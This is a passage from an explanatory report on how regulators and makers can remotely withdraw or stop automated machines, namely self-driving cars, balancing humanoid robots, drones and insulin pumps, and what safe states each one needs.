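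A month later, China's legislature took up a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a new chapter on autonomous vehicles. The draft would make the manufacturer or importer responsible if a car breaks a traffic rule while its automated driving is active, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that the company can avoid responsibility if it proves an exception. The public could comment on the draft until 26 September, according to the same article.

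This gives makers a financial reason to withdraw a function that keeps breaking the law, without an official having to order it. The incentive is weak where a fine is small compared with a day's revenue. It also does not cover driver assistance, which the draft leaves under the ordinary rules. Xinhua reported that Level 2 driver-assistance systems had reached 70.5% of passenger vehicles this year, so the new chapter changes nothing for most cars with some automation.

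The draft also requires owners to repair a vehicle that has a safety hazard and bars them from driving it on the road until the hazard is gone, according to the unofficial translation in Newly Possible's *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*. Read literally, this would require an owner to install a safety update before driving again.

### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

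Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a minister may authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle needs an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the maker or the software developer, which stays responsible for how the vehicle drives after it is sold. If nobody in the car is responsible for it, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey.

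The minister can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, which could affect every car of that type in Great Britain. This changes what the car may lawfully do, but the company still has to switch off the software. The Act's safety principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard close to the one Koopman uses. The government has said it will bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

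### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the EU's AI Act seem to fit remote shutdown. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk AI system, including through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". Article 20 requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act.

Neither article applies directly to cars under EU type approval, because Article 2 exempts them, along with aircraft, trains and some other products that have their own approval laws. Apart from a limited provision on test environments, only three parts of the Act apply to the AI in these products: the rule that classifies it as high-risk, the articles that amend the older laws, and a review clause.

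The amendments require the European Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 14, so the new rules could require a stop function in cars. Article 20 is in a separate part of the Act, on providers' duties, so the Commission does not have to take it into account. For cars, the duty to correct or recall comes from the type-approval regulation, (EU) 2018/858, which also lets national authorities restrict or recall dangerous vehicles.

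The Act set 2 August 2027 as the date when Articles 14 and 20 start to apply to AI in the products it fully covers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028. The two articles would not apply directly to type-approved cars under either date.

### When an owner refuses

Private owners in the United States may ignore a recall, although federal law restricts dealers from selling new cars with an unrepaired defect and rental companies from renting them out. At the end of 2025, about 24,000 cars covered by Tesla's Autopilot recall still lacked the update, and their owners could lawfully keep driving them.

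California has a stricter rule for privately owned cars at Level 3 and above. The maker must not let the automated driving system operate on public roads until the car has every safety and map update that the maker has validated and released for it. An owner who refuses an update can still drive by hand, so the rule protects other road users without immobilising the car. However, an owner who waits a week to see whether an update causes trouble, as the Jeep owners might have wished to do, loses automated driving for that week.

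The UK relies partly on insurance to get safety updates installed. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer may refuse to pay an owner whose self-driving car crashes because they failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. Other victims can still claim from the insurer, which may then recover the money from the owner. This works only if owners hear about the updates, so safety depends partly on how they are notified.

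Owners have little power to keep a function that the maker has withdrawn. California requires makers to tell buyers that they can use automated driving only while the maker holds a valid permit. If the state suspends the permit, the maker must stop deploying the affected cars with the feature switched on and tell owners why. Someone who paid for the feature may be entitled to a refund, but the maker can give one without leaving a dangerous function in use.

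### When the maker ends support or fails

A car can still be in use after its maker goes bankrupt. Under the U.S. Code, the maker's recall duties survive bankruptcy and have priority as a claim of the government. The right to a free remedy lasts 15 years from the car's first sale. But a claim on the bankrupt company's money does not keep its servers running or its engineers employed.

Fisker, a US maker of electric cars, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024. That October, American Lease, a leasing company that had agreed to buy more than 3,000 of the cars, told the court that Fisker had said it could not move the cars' data to a server that Fisker did not control. A company that owns a fleet can therefore be unable to update it.

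If the maker's servers shut down permanently, a function that runs until it receives an off command keeps running with any defects it has, while one that needs daily permission stops within a day. Stopping is safer for a Level 4 system, provided the cars are parked when it happens, but owners lose something they paid for even if it had no defect. The same can happen while the maker is still in business if the mobile network closes. US operators shut down their 3G networks in 2022, which disconnected many older cars.

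UN Regulation 155 requires security processes to continue until no vehicle of the type is in use, but if the company no longer exists, an authority cannot enforce this by withdrawing its certificate. A California permit lasts until the department suspends or revokes it or the maker surrenders it, so it does not end automatically when the company collapses.

Regulators could require a maker to place its keys and software with a trustee before it sells the first car. The trustee would be unlikely to have the engineers, data and test vehicles needed to repair a neural network, but switching off a function takes much less. A trustee that held only a separate shutdown key, limited to disabling automated driving in parked cars, could withdraw a dangerous function without being able to rewrite the cars' software. The servers and mobile connection would have to be paid for, perhaps from a deposit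 the maker pays on each car it sells.

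## Robots, drones and medical devices

A shutdown key that works only on parked cars is fairly harmless, because a parked car needs no software to stay where it is. For some other machines, being switched off can be the most dangerous state. A two-legged robot needs software to stand still, and a drone needs it to stay in the air. Many people with diabetes depend on a pump that has to deliver insulin day and night.

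### Stopping a robot arm

Most factory robots are arms bolted to the floor. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens to the power | Effect on a fixed arm | Effect on a walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once | The joint brakes grip and the arm stops, perhaps off its path | The robot falls, unless it is in a pose it can hold without power |
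| 1 | It stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The arm slows down along its path, then the brakes hold it | The robot can sit or kneel first, if its balance control works |
| 2 | It stays on after the stop | The arm holds its position | The robot stands and keeps balancing |

The *Glossary* from Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, calls category 0 an uncontrolled stop because every joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. The company says it uses category 0 for faults and exceeded safety limits, category 1 for the emergency stop and category 2 for protective stops. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, so an emergency stop always ends with the power off.

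Cutting power immediately is a safe way to stop a robot arm, because the arm cannot fall over and has brakes to hold its joints. This has few complications, although Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* warns that these "category 0" stops can wear out the brakes.

### Why a walking robot falls

The average humanoid robot is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE. If such a robot toppled like a rigid rod of length $L$, its head would hit the ground at $\sqrt{3gL}$, or about 25 km/h. The report warns that a falling robot could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

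One measure of balance that Prather and Keller list is the capture point, the place where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. In a simple model with the robot's mass concentrated at height $h$ and moving forward at speed $v$, the capture point is ahead of the mass by

$$v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}.$$

With $h = 0.9$ metres and a walking speed of 1 m/s, the distance is 30 cm. A robot that loses power in mid-step cannot put its foot there, so it falls. If its centre of mass starts 2 cm beyond the edge of the supporting foot, in the same model the gap grows to 50 cm, well past recovery, in about 1.2 seconds, which is too little time for a remote operator to intervene.

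A category 1 stop avoids this only if the robot can still move well enough to stop safely. Prather and Keller explain that a humanoid already in motion may need extra steps or arm movements to regain a stable position, and could hit somebody while making them. Most safety standards require that a stop not introduce new hazards, but this may be impossible to guarantee with a balancing robot.

Another problem with category 2 is that a humanoid standing motionless still senses and corrects its posture many times a second. A fault in its balance software can therefore make it fall even though it appears to have stopped.

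### Digit's safety controller

Agility Robotics, an American company, discovered one of these hazards in its own humanoid robot, Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell when communication with it failed, which created a new risk of injury.

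Agility put a dedicated safety computer inside its Digit robot, separate from the main control system, and added a category 1 stop that also works when communication is lost. The motors keep their power until Digit can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility still kept the robots behind barriers because it did not consider these measures sufficient to protect people nearby.

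In September 2026, the company unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. The company says the robot watches for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Sitting is sensible because a seated robot is lower and should need little or no balancing, so cutting its power is much less risky.

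This has not yet been shown to work reliably beside people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reported that Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours, but the earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence of how often a robot would fall on somebody. The article also describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

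Prather and Keller sketch a simple precaution that does not depend on a perfect stop. When a person comes within about the robot's height, the robot puts both feet on the ground and takes a pose that would make it fall away from the person if it lost power. The robot needs more clear space in the direction it is moving.

### Remote orders to a balancing robot

A maker that wants to withdraw faulty software from a fleet of humanoid robots needs to know which software keeps them upright. It can disable the program that chooses which box to lift and leave balance control running. If the fault is in the balance software, the robot has to use the faulty software to sit down, unless it has a simpler controller that engineers have verified separately. Prather and Keller note that some robots balance with learned policies, which makes the risk harder to assess.

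An order can also arrive while the robot is carrying something. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping halfway through a physical action can itself create risks, and recommends withdrawing a robot's permission at random moments in testing to see whether it follows its approved exit plan. If the robot is vulnerable during 1% of its working cycle, about 300 random tests give a 95% chance that at least one will catch it at a vulnerable moment. Engineers could find the weakness with fewer tests by targeting risky moments, such as when the robot has one foot in the air and is holding a 23 kg load.

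Digit's history supports keeping control close to the machine, at least for emergency functions, because the external controller failed when the link did. This is compatible with the maker having a remote off switch, since an onboard controller can receive an outside order and still use the robot's sensors to determine when it is safe to cut the power. There is less research on protecting that link from intruders. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, with cybersecurity and standards receiving less attention.

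### ISO 25785-1

No published international standard yet deals specifically with balancing robots in factories. According to the proposal for one from the standards body ISO, the existing standard for industrial robots leaves out the risks of mobility. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for personal care robots does not cover factories.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025. By mid-2026 it was a committee draft, which national bodies in the responsible committee could comment on. It still needed a wider vote before publication. According to ISO, it covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". These robots may have two legs, four legs or wheels.

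The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. ISO leaves homes and hospitals to other standards, which Prather and Keller consider unsuitable for humanoids without further work. Even for factories, the drafters have to decide how to measure a safe stop. Safety standards usually rate a protective function by its dangerous failures per hour, which suits a relay that wears out. A robot can lose its balance on a wet floor even when every part works, so Prather and Keller recommend also measuring how often it succeeds in realistic tests.

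### Drones

When a drone loses its radio link, it has to follow preloaded instructions. After a stop order, the link still works, so a pilot can choose where to land, but the basic options are the same.

| Action | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | The link will probably return soon, and the battery has plenty of charge | The drone uses up the energy it needs to get home |
| Return home | The route is clear and the battery will last | The drone may meet an obstacle or another aircraft |
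| Land at once | The ground below is clear, or the battery is nearly empty | It may land on a road, on water or near people |
| End the flight by stopping the motors | The drone is out of control and heading somewhere worse | It falls on whatever is below |

Hovering is safe only for a limited time. Suppose the battery will last another $B$ minutes and the drone must keep $R$ minutes in reserve for landing. If home is a distance $D$ away, the drone flies at speed $v$ and the headwind is $w$, it can hover for at most

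$$B - \frac{D}{v-w} - R.$$

A drone 3 km from home that flies at 12 m/s, with 15 minutes of battery and a 3-minute reserve, can hover for nearly 8 minutes before returning in still air. A headwind of 4 m/s cuts this to less than 6 minutes. In an 8 m/s headwind, the drone cannot get home with its reserve intact even if it leaves immediately, so it must land somewhere closer. A fixed instruction to hover for five minutes and then return, which would be safe in still air, could therefore cause a crash in a strong headwind.

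The best way to stop a drone also depends on its height. A drone at 120 metres that descends at 3 m/s takes 40 seconds to land, long enough for somebody to walk underneath. If its motors stop, it hits the ground after about five seconds, ignoring air resistance, and may travel up to 60 metres forwards as it falls. A parachute can help from that height, but at 5 metres it may not have time to open, and a controlled landing takes less than two seconds anyway.

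Stopping a drone's motors above people is hard to defend. For one category of drone flown over people, the FAA requires that any injury be no worse than a rigid object would cause by transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy, about 15 joules. A 1.5 kg drone gains that much by falling 1 metre, and 74 joules by falling 5. Drones bend and break on impact, so they transfer less of their energy than a rigid object would, but a fall from any normal flying height could still cause serious injury. Stopping the motors makes sense mainly when the alternative is worse, such as when the drone is about to enter an airliner's path.

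The FAA's main rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, leaves the choice between these actions to the pilot, who must ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard to people, aircraft or property if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. The drone must normally stay within the pilot's sight and below 400 feet (about 120 m). A pilot who can see the drone can choose a lost-link setting that suits the field or street, and warn people if the drone starts to come down.

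This arrangement is less suitable for delivery drones that fly beyond anyone's sight. A new rule for such flights, Part 108, was due by 7 December 2026, but the White House was still reviewing it on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The version the FAA proposed in 2025 would sometimes require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. A drone flying home without a link would particularly need this protection, because nobody on the ground could steer it away from an aircraft its sensors had missed. Ryan also reports that a government audit found gaps in the FAA's planning for keeping drones and crewed aircraft apart.

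Ordering a whole fleet to return at once can also overload its landing sites. Suppose 50 drones return to one landing pad at the same time, each with 10 minutes of battery left, and the pad can take one drone a minute. Only about 10 will land there before the rest run out of power. The operator has to spread the drones over many landing places or call them back in groups. Drones still on the ground are much easier to handle, since the operator can keep them there, as airlines did in the Airbus reversal.

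Supporters of fleet-wide withdrawal can get most of what they want by immediately barring new take-offs and letting drones already in the air land under control. A single command that stops every motor in the fleet would be far more dangerous, because an intruder who gained access to it could make all the drones fall at once. A drone may need a motor-stop command as a last resort, but the operator should have to send it to each drone separately.

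### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must take it as medicine. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Most of these algorithms are mathematical controllers rather than neural networks, but several adapt to the patient's recent insulin needs.

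If the sensor stops sending readings, the algorithm has nothing to base its doses on. The pump then usually falls back on a preset background rate of insulin, which the patient and a clinician have programmed into it. After 20 minutes without readings, the Omnipod 5, a pump worn on the skin, delivers either the preset rate or the rate the algorithm has learned, whichever is lower. The lower rate is the more cautious choice because too little insulin usually takes longer to become dangerous than too much, which gives the patient more time to notice the problem.

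The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, requires makers of insulin pumps that accept commands from a separate controller to ensure that safe therapy continues when the link fails. One example in the rule is a return to a preset delivery rate. In this form of degraded operation, the pump still delivers insulin but no longer adjusts the dose for meals, exercise or illness.

An example shows why switching the pump off is usually worse. Suppose a patient has a glucose level of 7 mmol/L (126 mg/dL) and needs 1 unit of background insulin an hour, and that each unit lowers glucose by 2.5 mmol/L.

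- If a faulty algorithm delivers double the background dose for two hours, the two extra units eventually bring glucose down to about 2 mmol/L. The patient could lose consciousness.
- If the pump is off for two hours, the two missing units eventually raise glucose to about 12 mmol/L, which is too high but usually treatable.
- If it stays off for six hours, glucose heads towards 22 mmol/L.

These figures are rough because the body's response is not linear. But they show why a pause in insulin delivery can be a treatment if it is short and an emergency if it is long. Many automated systems stop delivery automatically when they predict that glucose will fall too low. However, pumps contain only fast-acting insulin, so the patient has no long-lasting supply in the body. If delivery stays off, the patient can within hours develop ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood that can be fatal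 without treatment.

Stopping an insulin pump does not remove insulin already under the skin. After an overdose, the patient may need sugar as well as a pause in delivery, so the pump's alarm has to keep working while delivery is stopped.

A maker that finds a dangerous fault in an insulin pump's dosing algorithm should switch the pump to the preset dose, keep the protection against low glucose if that part of the software is sound, and tell the patient at once. The preset dose may be out of date, for example if a child has grown during a year of automatic dosing. Regularly prompting patients to review it would make remote disablement safer.

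### A phone update that drained insulin pumps

In 2024, an app update stopped insulin pumps without changing the pumps' own software. Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of an iPhone app that connects to its t:slim X2 pump. According to the FDA's recall notice, the app could crash and restart repeatedly. Each cycle caused extra Bluetooth communication with the pump, which could drain its battery and shut it down earlier than the patient expected.

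The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. The notice listed 85,863 affected devices in the United States and, by mid-April 2024, 224 reported injuries and no deaths. If each report came from a different patient, about 0.26% of users reported an injury. By the rule of three, a first release to about 1,150 patients would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one reported injury, if Tandem had waited long enough for the battery to run down and the patient to report it.

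As with the Jeep hybrids, the failure appeared in a different unit from the one the company had updated. Testing the app alone on a phone would have revealed the crashes but not their effect on the pump. Tandem released a newer version, 2.7.1, to fix the problem. Apple's App Store does not let ordinary users go back to an earlier version of an app, so Tandem would have needed a new version number even to return to the old code.

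The pump's basic functions would have been safer if the phone could not have drained the battery they relied on. For example, a pump could cut its Bluetooth link when the battery runs low and save the remaining charge for delivering insulin and sounding alarms.

### The FDA's change control plans

A maker of an AI medical device normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, final since December 2024, asks for three parts:

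1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining a model on data from a new sensor.
2. A protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests the new version must pass and the way it reaches users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the plan controls the risks.

If a change stays within the plan and passes the tests, the maker can release it without another application. A change outside the plan may need a new application. Approving the plan in advance avoids some of the delay that type approval can impose on urgent repairs to cars, but the FDA has to judge the maker's tests before the new model exists.

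The law lets the FDA require labelling, performance standards for the changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan, but it does not require a way to restore the earlier version. A maker can include rollback in its update procedures, and the FDA could press for it during review, but the guidance is not legally binding.

UN Regulation 156 leaves much the same gap for cars. The FDA does have recall powers, and makers normally have 10 working days to report a correction made to reduce a health risk. But if a patient depends on a device every hour, the maker needs to test the return to the earlier version before releasing the new one. The test should include the patient's settings, in case the newer version has changed them.

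### How the machines compare

The times in the table are rough and depend on the fault and the surroundings.

| Machine | Safe state | Time available to reach it | Who can take over | What nobody should switch off remotely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Stopped away from traffic | Seconds to minutes | Remote staff within limits, or a person at the scene | Brakes, steering and the sensing needed to stop, while the car is moving |
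| Fixed robot arm | Stopped with its brakes on | Usually a second or less | Staff on site | Joint brakes and the emergency stop |
| Legged robot | Sitting or kneeling, then power off | About a second once it starts to tip | Nobody during a fall, staff on site afterwards | Balance control, until the robot is down |
| Drone | On the ground, away from people | Until the battery runs out, or seconds if it loses control | The pilot, if the link works | Motors and flight control in the air, except to prevent a worse crash |
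| Insulin pump | Preset dose running, with a pause if glucose is low | Minutes to an hour or two after an overdose, a few hours without insulin | The patient or a carer, with injections or sugar | Background insulin and alarms |
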